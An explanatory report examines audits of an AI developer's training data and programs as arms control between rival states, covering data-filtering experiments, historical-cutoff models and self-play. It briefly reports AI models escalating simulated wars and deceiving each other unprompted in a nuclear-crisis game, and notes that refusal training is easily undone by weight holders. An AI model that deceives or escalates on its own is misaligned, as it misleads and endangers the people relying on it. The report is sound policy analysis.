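# Checking What a Rival State's AI Was Not Trained On: Audits of Training Data and Programs

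## What is the proposal, and why would a state want it?

An audit of AI training data is a possible form of arms control in which one state would let a rival examine the material it used to build an AI system, to check that certain content was missing. Older agreements let governments count each other's missiles or walk through each other's factories. Under this one, inspectors would examine a huge body of text, code and images, along with the software that turns it into a working model. Researchers have written very little about this specific arrangement. Most of the relevant work comes from neighbouring subjects, such as the filtering of training data, the verification of AI agreements and the history of arms control. The proposal is still an idea under examination, which nobody has developed into a programme.

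Suppose states A and B are both trying to build advanced AI, and A is ahead. A invites inspectors from B to examine its training corpus and its training programs. The corpus is all the text, code, images and records that A used to train its most capable model, at every stage. The programs are the code that did the training, including the filters, the simulators and the rules for scoring the model's attempts. The inspectors search the corpus and the programs for excluded content, which is the material A has promised to keep out. Depending on the bargain, this could be physics papers or war games played against B, though both examples are only illustrations and neither comes from a treaty text.

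In this way, A offers B an assurance, meaning evidence that A will not, or cannot, use a capability against B. This assurance is hard to give because it rests on a negative claim. A can easily show B that a document is in a collection of trillions of words, but not that it is absent.

Using B's own inspectors would at least be normal practice. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) found that treaties between two states use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Treaties among many states use an institution's inspectors nearly half the time, because hundreds of mutual inspections would be impossible to coordinate.

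### What each exclusion is for

Leaving out physics papers is meant to stop A's model from helping A invent weapons that B cannot defend against. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* gives a typical list of what the first country to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) might gain: AI-enabled cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulses, new kinds of drone, much better missile defences and advanced nuclear weapons. Pulse weapons, missile defences and warheads depend on physics, but removing every physics paper from the training data would leave B as exposed to cyberattacks as before.

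Planners worry about how fast such weapons might arrive. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper by four authors at OpenAI, uses submarines as an example. Nuclear powers keep some of their missiles on submarines because nobody can reliably find the boats. If by 2030 AI were making undersea sensing advance ten times faster, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040. Before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines was first deployed, detection science would be fifty years beyond where planners had expected it to be when that boat retired. An AI capable of this would presumably need to know a lot about acoustics, optics and signal processing, which is the knowledge that a physics exclusion is supposed to withhold.

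War games raise a different fear. A war game is a rehearsal of a conflict in which people or computers move forces about under rules and see who comes out ahead. Militaries already use AI for war-gaming and for generating plausible strategies, as the Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) notes. What B would dread is a model that has fought a million simulated campaigns over B's own coastline, against B's actual forces, and has found the openings that B's staff officers missed. That is a practised plan against a particular enemy. The exclusion therefore names the enemy, and A could go on training its model on chess, on the Napoleonic Wars or on a conflict with an invented country. (How closely the invented country may resemble B is the sort of thing negotiators would have to settle.)

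The exclusion would forbid only war games that change the model, where the results feed back into it and make it better at beating B. A state evidently doesn't need to train a model on war games to use it in one. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a study that ran five off-the-shelf, general-purpose models, including GPT-4, through simulated invasions and cyberattacks. All five escalated the conflicts to a statistically significant degree.

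Nobody can say with much confidence how large either danger is. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in national security, and their list of open technical questions includes when and how AI will speed up militarily significant science and what would let it surpass humans at devising strategy. None of the people they interviewed was confident of predicting the future of AI in this field.

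### Why documents are not enough

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, which engineers call parameters or weights. In pretraining, the stage at which the model takes in most of its text, a program feeds it a passage, has it assign probabilities to whatever might come next, and then nudges the numbers so that the word that really came next would have received a higher probability. (The units are in fact fragments of words, or tokens.) If *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on are the tokens of the corpus in order, and θ stands for all the parameters together, pretraining looks for the θ that makes this sum as large as possible:

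Σ log *p*θ(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

The corpus enters the formula directly, as the *x*'s. Everything the model learns at this stage comes from them, and an inspector can in principle read them.

Reinforcement learning, which developers usually apply afterwards, works by trial and error. The model acts in some environment, a reward function scores the result, and the program shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. Training now maximises the expected reward, E[*R*(τ)], where τ is a whole episode that the model itself produced, such as a game, an attempted proof or a campaign, so no document has to exist beforehand. Pruet and colleagues cite the classic demonstration, in which Mnih and his co-authors trained neural networks to play Atari video games from raw screen images, without examples of human play. In some cases the networks played better than human experts. Pruet and colleagues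 conclude that a developer can specify what a model should do with either a set of examples or a reward function, and that either will work given enough computing power and data.

This changes what an inspector needs to examine. A physics library is stored in the corpus as files, but a war game against B may exist only as a simulator, with a map of B's coast, a table of B's forces and a line of code that awards a point whenever B's air defences collapse. A could generate millions of games from it, train on them and delete them. Inspectors who saw only the documents would then report, accurately, that the corpus contained no war games. Similarly, a simulator of plasmas or shock waves that rewards good designs could teach a model a fair amount of physics without a single paper. The audit therefore has to cover the training programs as well as the corpus, and those programs are likely to be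 among the things a leading developer least wants a competitor to see.

### The fear that an audit would answer

Opening such material to a rival makes sense only if the rival might otherwise do something worse than copy it. The main danger discussed in the literature is war. Some writers believe that the first state to build very powerful AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The paper, which is about the United States and its adversaries, says those adversaries would most fear "trampling", the use of such an advantage to end another country's existence as a sovereign state. It also says that it is not at all clear such an advantage is possible. But a government that expects to be at a rival's mercy in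 five years has a reason to go to war while it still can.

Karl Mueller, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, calls this preventive attack and regards it as the path to conflict most relevant to the AI race. An attacker could target data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves or the people who build them, using anything from missiles to sabotage that nobody ever traces. Mueller compares a Chinese leadership facing decisive defeat in the race to Japan's government in 1941, whose strategic desperation led it into a disastrous war. He adds that Beijing may not want to attack at all. It might be content to let the Americans develop the technology first, then steal what it can and put it to better use.

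AI makes this old problem harder because, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments looking at the same model may reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead. They argue that even a groundless fear of a first strike could make a state quick to attack in a crisis. An article in Lawfare suggests that preventing war might require credible evidence that "very specific kinds of AI" are not being built, and the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) predicts that an accepted way of verifying developers' claims would reduce geopolitical tension.

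Patell and Guest put the choice into a small formal model, which helps show how much reassurance B would need. If B attacks early, it loses *c*, the damage from a war. If it waits and A tramples it, it loses *V*, which is greater than *c*. If it waits and A leaves it alone, it loses nothing. B therefore does better to attack whenever the probability *p* of being trampled is greater than *c*/*V*. As an invented example, if B would lose a fifth as much from a war as from subjugation, its leaders have a reason to strike once they think the probability of being trampled exceeds 20%.

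Patell and Guest name three things an adversary may be unsure of: that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the leading state is on course to get one, and that it would use the advantage to trample others. B's estimate of *p* is the product of the three probabilities, each taken on the assumption that the one before it holds. If each is 90%, *p* is about 73%, far above the threshold. If each is 50%, *p* is 12.5%, and B does not act. A therefore has to bring *p* below the threshold, which takes less than proving itself harmless, and keep it there, perhaps only until B catches up or the strategic situation changes in some other way.

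Patell and Guest doubt that rivals see much difference between the US government and the companies that build the country's leading models. This weakens the objection that an agreement between governments would miss those companies. The Pentagon already buys from them. After DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level, Chinese military researchers treated this as a measure of American state power, though Alphabet owned DeepMind.

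### Why promises and sacrifices fall short

A's saying that it means no harm does little to lower *p*, because an aggressive A would say the same. Scholars of international relations have therefore studied costly signals, which are actions with drawbacks so large that only a sincere government would take them. Patell and Guest review the known kinds and find that most work badly when a decisive advantage is at stake.

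A sunk cost is a sum *m* that A spends now whatever it does later. Let *G* be what an aggressive A would gain by trampling B. Trampling then leaves A with *G* − *m*, and restraint leaves it with −*m*. Because *m* cancels out, an aggressive A tramples however much it has spent, and it will gladly spend the money if this keeps B from acting against it in the meantime. Costs that A has agreed to pay in instalments, whatever it does, fail for the same reason. A stronger option in the model is what Fearon, the political scientist from whom Patell and Guest adapt it, called tying hands, where A pays *m* only if it breaks its word. An aggressive A then compares *G* − *m* with zero, and holds back if *m* is at least as large as *G*. However, the usual penalty for a broken promise is a damaged reputation, which probably wouldn't outweigh domination of the world. Patell and Guest are somewhat more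 hopeful about costs that A pays in advance and recovers by behaving well. For example, A might keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that the hosts could seize or destroy them. But a country that AI has made vastly richer might consider trivial a stake that looks enormous today.

They call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, which is that governments change. B might be right to trust A's present leaders and still fear their successors, or fear what the same leaders would become once nobody could resist them.

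A training-data audit belongs to another family of measures, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees. These are steps that would make it difficult or impossible for A to trample B, whatever A later wanted. For AI systems, such a guarantee can concern capabilities or propensities. A guarantee about capabilities means that A's systems cannot, for example, design wonder weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. A guarantee about propensities means that the systems might be able to do these things but would refuse, even when their own operators asked. Evidence that A's systems were not trained on war games against B or on physics papers would support a guarantee about capabilities.

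If A's model cannot do the task in question, B does not need to care who governs A or how tempted they are, and both problems with costly signals no longer apply. A model that merely refuses the task reassures B much less, because anyone who holds a model's weights can easily undo the training that makes it refuse, and A holds the weights.

Patell and Guest are nonetheless cautious about guarantees of either sort, partly for reasons that bear on an audit. Dangerous abilities may emerge as a by-product of general improvement, in which case A would have to remove them, not just avoid training them in, and a clean corpus would be weaker evidence that the model lacks them. B would also have to believe that A has no other highly capable system hidden away. A model that lacked some ability might help to build a successor that has it. And a model with no weapons knowledge might still contribute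 to research that A's human engineers use to make weapons. Excluding physics entirely seems intended to prevent this last problem, but A would also lose the model's help with reactors, medical scanners and new materials. Patell and Guest think A might lose too much under constraints that broad to accept them.

The closest published idea to the physics exclusion seems to be in Aarne and Petrie (2025), *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which discusses a proposed device built into AI chips that could verify or restrict what the chips compute. One possible use is to support "sovereignty guarantees", which could include a promise not to develop technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. For foreseeable weapons, such as advanced missile defence, they think a treaty is relatively feasible even without special chips, and note that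 one existed in the past. For weapons that nobody has yet imagined, checking the promise would in the long run mean monitoring a state's entire research ecosystem. Excluding a whole subject avoids part of this problem because negotiators have to name only the science, not the weapon, but for the same reason it also excludes much that is harmless. Aarne and Petrie do mention controls on training data in biology. They suggest that the devices might detect and block training on risky biological data on ordinary civilian chips, so that such training could happen only in controlled facilities.

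The two sides might value such a bargain differently. A state in the lead would much prefer to promise to leave others' deterrents alone, since it can then keep most of the benefits of its AI. A state that is behind may expect to be too weak to make demands by the time the unforeseen weapons appear, so it may prefer to use its current leverage to demand limits on the leader's overall capabilities.

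### Reassurance as a strategy

In his chapter, Mueller treats this kind of bargain as one of several ways to avert an attack. A state can protect its AI projects so that attacks would fail, threaten to retaliate, or "reassure and reward" the rival by making peace look better to it. The last option includes joint AI development, transparency to allay suspicions, and even deliberately leaving one's own AI infrastructure open to attack. Mueller is not especially optimistic about this approach between Washington and Beijing in the near term, because reputations change slowly, rivals give more weight to actions than to words, and benign intentions can turn hostile. He thinks rewards tend to work best when they continue only while the other side behaves well, which would favour repeated inspections over a single visit.

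He also points out that any audit would have a drawback, because openness about how a state develops its technology tends to make a rival better able to attack, even though it may also make the rival less suspicious and hostile. Inspectors who examine A's training programs learn about A's AI effort, and some of what they learn would be useful to a saboteur.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Michael Mazarr proposes restraint as an alternative to "mutual assured AI malfunction", a doctrine under which great powers would threaten to sabotage any rival's project that seemed about to achieve dominance. Mazarr does not find the threat credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that neither is likely to have intelligence good enough to justify starting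 a war, particularly as there is no obvious threshold at which to strike. He proposes that both countries formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also be transparent about its posture and restrained in its use of new AI capabilities, to avoid giving the impression that it meant to subjugate anyone.

Mazarr accepts that such promises would not be enough on their own, because trust is too low, and he treats them as a base for further confidence-building measures. An audit of training data could be one of these, though it would be far more intrusive than any he lists. Restraint is only one of four elements in his strategy, along with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, most important to him, a society that can absorb shocks.

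### How much assurance is needed?

All this assumes that B has something to fear, and some political scientists think the danger is exaggerated. James Fearon, in a chapter in the same volume as Mueller's, argues that nuclear deterrence will survive advanced AI. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would need high confidence in an enormously complex operation that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. The defender can respond cheaply with decoys, random movements, and control systems that have no connection to outside networks. Following a suggestion by Andrew Lim, Fearon notes that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, missile submarines could operate in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where antisubmarine forces could not reach them. A perfect missile defence would be even harder to achieve, and an enemy could bypass it by smuggling bombs into the country. Fearon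 concludes that there is less reason to take costly or extreme measures out of fear that a rival will reach advanced AI first.

The argument applies mainly to the physics exclusion, since it concerns wonder weapons. Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, makes one that applies to the war games. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he observes that competing armies learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant part of the time. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 was a gamble that depended on a successful deception. Had the French and British commanders understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off the attacking army. AI might find the best plan available, but that plan would still be a gamble. On this view, a plan that A's model has practised a million times is less useful than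 it sounds, because B can rearrange its forces.

Fearon and Weisiger both allow that AI could make some difference. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help a state seize territory in some contexts, and mentions a possible Chinese attempt to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Weisiger thinks AI is most likely to outdo humans in cyberattacks. Their arguments therefore count against the fear of subjugation more than the fear of losing a limited war. A rehearsed plan would be most useful in a limited war over a known place, with known forces on each side, so their criticism may weaken the case for excluding war games less than the case for excluding physics.

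If B's leaders agree with Fearon, they need an audit much less. Suppose they put the chance that a decisive advantage is possible at 10%. Then *p* cannot exceed 10%, whatever they think of A's intentions, and with war a fifth as bad as subjugation, they have no reason to attack even if A shows them nothing. Weisiger similarly concludes that preventive war over AI should be unlikely, but only to the extent that policymakers share his assessment. Mueller doubts that policymakers can be relied on to share it. He argues that what leaders believe about AI matters more for stability than what AI can actually do.

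## Does a model lack an ability if the content was left out of its training?

Suppose B's inspectors correctly confirm that A's training corpus contains no physics papers and no war games against B. This should reassure B only if leaving out that material makes A's model bad at physics and at planning a war against B. Researchers have begun to test whether omitting a subject has this effect, mostly in biology and medicine. They train two models that differ only in their data, one on a full corpus and the other on the same corpus with a subject removed, which is called data filtering. They then test both models on that subject.

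### Removing a slice of biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, probably the most thorough public experiment, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to try to keep language models from learning biology that might help someone make a bioweapon. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading commercial systems, and each trained on about 550 billion tokens. A program first searched every document for 6,178 technical terms that another AI model had extracted from papers on risky biology. The filter kept documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 91% of the main corpus, without further checks. The rest went to a classifier, a small language model trained to distinguish risky biology from ordinary biology. Running both stages on the whole corpus added 0.83% to the computation needed for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the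 classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the main corpus.

The test was a public set of multiple-choice questions about dual-use virology and similar topics. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original set, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 42.97% and the strictly filtered one 35.37%; guessing would score 25%. In a harder format, where the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, the unfiltered model scored 36.34% and the filtered one 24.44%, which is no better than guessing. Filtering barely changed the average on four tests of general knowledge and comprehension, which went from 56.05% to 55.53%.

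Since a guesser gets a quarter of the answers right, it helps to ask what share of the model's real advantage over guessing survived. If *a* is the unfiltered model's accuracy, *f* the filtered model's and *g* the accuracy of guessing, the share is

(*f* − *g*) / (*a* − *g*)

This is 58% for the multiple-choice questions and zero for the harder format. The difference may arise because a model can learn tricks for answering multiple-choice questions without learning any biology.

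*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) used the same formula for a similar experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, so the model kept two thirds of its advantage over guessing. Scores on ordinary subjects did not drop significantly. The loss of one third is real but not very reassuring, and we can't tell from the figures whether the filter missed some of the text or the model worked out answers from what was left.

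Companies may have better results that they don't publish. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune (2025) that commercial developers avoid revealing how they prepare their data because of competition and copyright. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of a model whose weights it released.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training on the forbidden subject. The team's training run took about 17 hours on two chips, and they concede that this isn't a large amount of training in absolute terms. A state with its own data centres could train the models much further.

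The next result is worse for B. The team used the abstracts of biology papers to write 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but easy with it. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models performed well, as did the unfiltered ones. Filtering had removed knowledge from the models but not their ability to use text in the prompt. A's physicists could likewise give their model textbooks along with each question. Prompts aren't part of the training corpus, so A would still pass an honest audit. But finding an answer in a paragraph is much easier than designing a weapon from a textbook, and the experiment tested only the easier task.

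### Larger models

All these models are small by the standards of 2026, so B would want to know how well filtering works on larger ones. The effect of filtering grows with model size when each filtered model is compared with an unfiltered model of the same size.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared deleting whole documents with deleting only the medical words and phrases within them. They measured the damage by how much training computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model, this was about 1/30 of the computation actually used when documents were deleted, and less than 1/7,000 when words and phrases were deleted. Models filtered either way scored close to chance on two sets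 of medical exam questions.

The closest thing to a published test of excluding physics from training is *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models on data that kept general scientific papers but left out either all four of nuclear physics, virology, cybersecurity and a rare programming language, or three of the four. If an ordinary model trains for *S* steps but needs only *s* steps to predict nuclear physics papers as well as the filtered model ever does, the filtered model's score is *s*/*S*. A score of 1 means that filtering had no effect. Averaged over the removed subjects, the score fell as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can get from any text, while large models also learn the content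 of particular subjects, which a filtered model has no way to learn.

However, these scores compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one, and B is afraid of what A's model can do in absolute terms. Filtered models also improve with size, only more slowly. If the handicap stayed at a factor of 7,000, A could make it up with slightly fewer than four tenfold increases in training computation. A factor of 30 would take one and a half. The handicap grew with the size of the model, so catching up would take longer, but Roland and colleagues had not verified that the trend continues in models as large as the leading ones.

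The filter also has to catch nearly all the documents it is meant to exclude. Roland and colleagues repeated their experiment with half the labels missing, so half of those documents stayed in the training data. The filtered model then scored 0.85, meaning it knew the excluded subjects about as well as the ordinary model did 85% of the way through training. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can work if its user sets it to delete more, though this also removes more harmless text.

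O'Brien has since warned in a LessWrong post that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will not hold up as models become more capable. This warning is compatible with the scaling results, which measured how well models predict text on a subject they have never studied. O'Brien is worried about people who supply the missing material later, in a prompt or through more training. A more capable model will presumably make better use of that material.

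### From virology to physics

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that filtering had worked much less well when others used it to stop models producing toxic text. They suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge that comes from a small subset of the training documents. Some physics knowledge is of this kind, such as the probability that a given isotope captures a neutron of a given energy. This is a measured number, and a model could probably learn it only from a few reports and tables.

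Most physics, by contrast, appears in many kinds of documents. Mechanics, heat, electricity and optics are covered in school textbooks, exam papers, repair manuals, patents for motors and lenses, and the code of video games that simulate gravity. Mathematics texts contain physics too. A corpus that keeps its books on differential equations keeps the wave equation and the heat equation, usually with the examples of the vibrating string and the cooling rod. Excluding only physics papers would therefore leave a model with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of the subject, while excluding physics in general would mean removing material from nearly every technical document A owns. Anthropic accepts in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that some abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

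The nuclear physics experiment doesn't settle this question. Roland and colleagues removed about 40 million tokens of specialist papers, out of more than 16 billion tokens in one of the main experiments. They labelled documents by source collection, so web pages about reactors and fission presumably stayed in the general text. They also measured only how well the model predicted text, and a model can fail to predict the name of a detector but still reason correctly about a shock wave. The same paper proposes a method that confines a subject to a removable part of the network. When the team deleted that part, predictions got worse mainly for a sparse set of specialised words. This suggests that a model trained without nuclear papers lacks much of the vocabulary and many of the facts, but it doesn't show how much worse the model would be at solving problems.

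There is also evidence that models can learn from small fragments of text on a subject. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, still learned some basic French from phrases that English writers had quoted in passing. Removing physics from a model's training data would leave behind many more fragments than there were of French.

Models can even infer facts that no document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave a model further training on nothing but the distances between known cities and an unnamed one, which was identified only by a code number. The model could then say that the city was Paris. A filter that looked for the name would have found nothing to remove. The model already knew about Paris, though, and matching hints to a familiar city is easier than finding a new law of nature. In another experiment,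 which came closer to that kind of discovery, a model given further training only on the inputs and outputs of an unknown mathematical function could write down its definition. The researchers found this kind of inference unreliable, especially in smaller models and with complicated patterns, so B would not have to assume that every excluded fact comes back, but A couldn't promise that none would.

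### Models that know only the past

A cleaner way to exclude physics is to exclude everything written after a certain date. If a model is trained only on text written up to 1913, its training data can't describe the neutron, which James Chadwick discovered in 1932, or nuclear fission, which was discovered in 1938. Several groups have built such models, mainly for historians and social scientists.

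Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on English texts from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of them books from Harvard's libraries. To see whether the cutoff had worked, they gave it descriptions of 2,344 historical events, with their dates, and measured its surprise as

−log₂ *p*(description and date) / length in bytes

where *p* is the probability that the model assigned to the words. Models with a historical cutoff were more surprised by events that came after it, while a modern model was about equally surprised by events of every period. So leaving content out does show up in what a model expects, which is what the proposal needs.

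Later knowledge still leaked into the training data. Scans of old books contain modern library stamps, catalogue entries, editors' notes and bits of web code. Luo and colleagues wrote rules to remove this material but call complete removal challenging. They point out that talkie, a larger model trained by another group on text from before 1931, can correctly name the American president of 1936. Dates are about the easiest thing to filter by, since publishers print them on title pages. Filtering out a subject such as physics is harder because individual paragraphs carry no comparable label.

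*Introducing talkie* (Levine and colleagues, 2026) repeats a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could work out general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915, by itself. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, Riemann's geometry of curved spaces was half a century old, and astronomers had long known of a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. Nobody had yet put these pieces together. If a model could do so, leaving out the latest papers would give B very little protection, because A's model could work out their findings itself.

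The historical models are still too weak for the test to mean much. Luo and colleagues ran several of them on a set of easy school science questions, most with four options. Their own model got 43.3% right and talkie got 55.8%, compared with 77.4% for a small modern model. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes Michael Hla's attempt to find out whether a model trained on pre-1900 text could derive quantum mechanics. A model that appears to be Hla's scored 36.7% on the same questions. Modern wording may account for some of the low scores, but a model that does this badly on school science will not derive general relativity. B would learn nothing from that failure about what a strong model could do with the same training text.

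Old text is also scarce. Luo and colleagues had 54 billion tokens, about a tenth of what O'Brien's models trained on. According to The Decoder, talkie's developers think they could collect more than a trillion, enough for a model comparable to GPT-3.5, from 2022. A success would also be hard to interpret because, after the case of the 1936 president, sceptics would ask whether a footnote about Einstein had got into the training data.

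### Deriving what nobody has written

Mathematics gives better evidence here, because a proof that nobody has found yet can't be in a training corpus. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose and revise computer programs, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, call this the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. In 2026 AI systems also solved open problems in mathematics, including several that Paul Erdős had posed. But a corpus can hold more than people realise. Terence Tao, who keeps a public list of AI contributions to Erdős's problems, records that some of the proofs turned out to have been published already.

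The results that really were new are evidence against relying on the exclusion of listed documents. If A's corpus lacks the key papers on some pulse weapon but contains all the physics around them, a system that can find new proofs might well work out what those papers say. The results are weaker evidence against excluding a whole field, because the systems that found them had presumably trained on a great deal of mathematics, and nobody has shown what those systems could do without it.

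Physics also depends on measurement in a way that mathematics doesn't. Even a very clever reader of the 1911 literature could not have calculated the critical mass of uranium, because the calculation needs measurements that experimenters made only decades later. An exclusion might therefore work best for experimental data, such as how sound carries through a particular stretch of sea, and worst for theory. But A's own scientists have the data and can put them in a prompt.

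A reader on LessWrong asked whether filtering is still useful once models can re-derive what they have missed. One reply, posted under the summary by Roland and colleagues, said it is, because working knowledge out again takes more computation than remembering it, and because a company that runs its own model can watch for users who feed in dangerous material. Such monitoring doesn't help B, since A is the one running the model. The extra computation is more useful to B, because an exclusion that only slows A down could still be worth having. As Patell and Guest observe, a rival may need reassurance only until the strategic situation changes.

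### War games

Leaving out war games raises a different problem, because the strongest game-playing systems learned without records of human play. The version of DeepMind's AlphaGo that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had first studied human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero beat the older version 100 games to none after three days of playing against itself. A year later, the same group's AlphaZero did much the same in chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

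In self-play, the program takes both sides. At each position its network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win, and a search uses these suggestions to look some way ahead. The program plays a move that the search favours and carries on to the end of the game. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

Here *z* is the actual result, *v* is the result the network predicted, π(*a*) is how strongly the search favoured move *a*, and *p*(*a*) is how strongly the network favoured it. (The full formula has another term, which keeps the parameters from growing too large.) The program generates all four quantities itself and needs only the rules of the game from outside.

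The simulator supplies the rules of a war game, so an exclusion that covers it ought to work for systems like AlphaZero. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that mastered chess could not play Go. By the same logic, a network that has practised on an invented country has no particular skill against B. It is also unclear how much A would gain from breaking its promise. The rules of Go are exact, but a simulated war over B's coast relies on guesses about B's missiles, repair crews and willingness to fight. A network that always wins in the simulator may only have learned to exploit errors in those guesses.

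But these systems get their strength from search as well as training. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 when it searched ahead during a game and 3,055 when it used its network alone. A could likewise wait until a crisis, run thousands of simulated campaigns against B and pick the best plan. The exclusion permits this as long as the model never learns from the simulations. The search would probably be less efficient, because a network with no experience of the conflict is bad at judging which plans to examine further.

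General-purpose language models are a harder case, because they already have some strategic skill. The off-the-shelf models in the study that Help Net Security described could take part in simulated invasions with no special preparation. More recently, Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had three commercial models play the leaders of rival powers in a nuclear crisis. The models tried to deceive each other without being told to, and they reasoned about what their opponents believed. They presumably learned this from ordinary texts, such as history, diplomacy, game theory and fiction, which would all stay in the training data if war games against B were excluded. Such a model would still lack knowledge of B's forces, but A's officers could type that in.

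These studies mostly test whether models escalate, not whether they plan well, and neither shows that a language model would outperform a competent military staff. No published experiment seems to compare a model trained on war games against a particular country with a similar model not trained on them. B would need such an experiment to judge how useful this exclusion is. For now, the case for it is fairly good for specialised systems trained by self-play and weak for general ones.

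### What civilian science would lose

Civilians would lose almost nothing if a model weren't trained on war games against B, since nobody needs a simulated invasion to design a drug or forecast the weather. They would lose more if physics were left out, because both tasks depend on it.

Some of the loss comes from imprecise filters. When O'Brien and colleagues tried their word search on a test set that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98% of the risky documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was risky. The list of suspect terms included "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells". Anyone writing a comparable list for physics would have to decide whether to include "energy" and "field". Better classifiers help, but filtering still tends to harm neighbouring subjects. Chen and colleagues found that overly strict filtering for weapons mainly harmed ordinary chemistry and biology, and when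 Rathi and Radford removed medicine, the model became slightly weaker in biology but not in the other sciences. For physics, the neighbouring subjects include chemistry, electronics, materials science, climate research and most of engineering.

A filter that worked would cause the larger loss. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for something dangerous, so they counted it as a success that their models did no better than guessing on medical exams. A model that did equally badly at physics would be no use to people who design solar cells, plan radiotherapy or work on fusion, and A would have spent a fortune on training it.

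Researchers have found ways to soften this trade-off for companies, but these don't work for rival states. Roland and colleagues propose giving each dangerous subject its own removable module. One training run then yields a model with 16 possible settings, and a company can leave the virology module in for a vetted laboratory and take it out for everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that a company could let trusted users connect a filtered model to a database of the missing knowledge. Both ideas assume that whoever controls access is trustworthy. Here A controls access, and Roland and colleagues found that turning a module back up restores the ability in full. Anything that lets A's hospitals and power companies use the model's knowledge of physics would let its weapons laboratories use it too.

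A could offer a narrower exclusion, perhaps only the physics of warheads or of detecting submarines. A would lose little training text or general ability. In the experiment by Roland and colleagues, nuclear papers were 0.25% of the training text, and the filtered models scored 0.99 on average on general tests. But a narrow exclusion covers only the weapons that negotiators have thought of, and it leaves related physics in the corpus that the model could draw on.

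## How could an auditor show that content is absent from a huge dataset?

A narrow exclusion also makes the inspectors' work harder. The rarer the excluded content is, the more of the corpus they must search before finding none is good evidence that it is absent. Suppose A has given B's inspectors a corpus of 20 billion documents, and B has separately established that it is the one A used for training. The inspectors would first have to agree with A on what counts as excluded content. They could then index the corpus, search it for known texts and similar wording, and run a classifier over every document. Finally, they would read the documents these methods flagged and a random sample of the rest.

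Nobody seems to have published an audit of this kind, but most of the tools exist because researchers search training corpora for other reasons. Newspapers in an American copyright case have also searched OpenAI's training data for their own articles.

### Deciding what counts

A list of sources is the easiest definition to check. A could promise to leave out everything from certain physics journals and preprint collections, and the inspectors could look for those titles. Roland and colleagues labelled their nuclear papers in roughly this way. But the list would miss a doctoral thesis on a university website, or a journal article that the author had reposted on a personal page without the journal's name.

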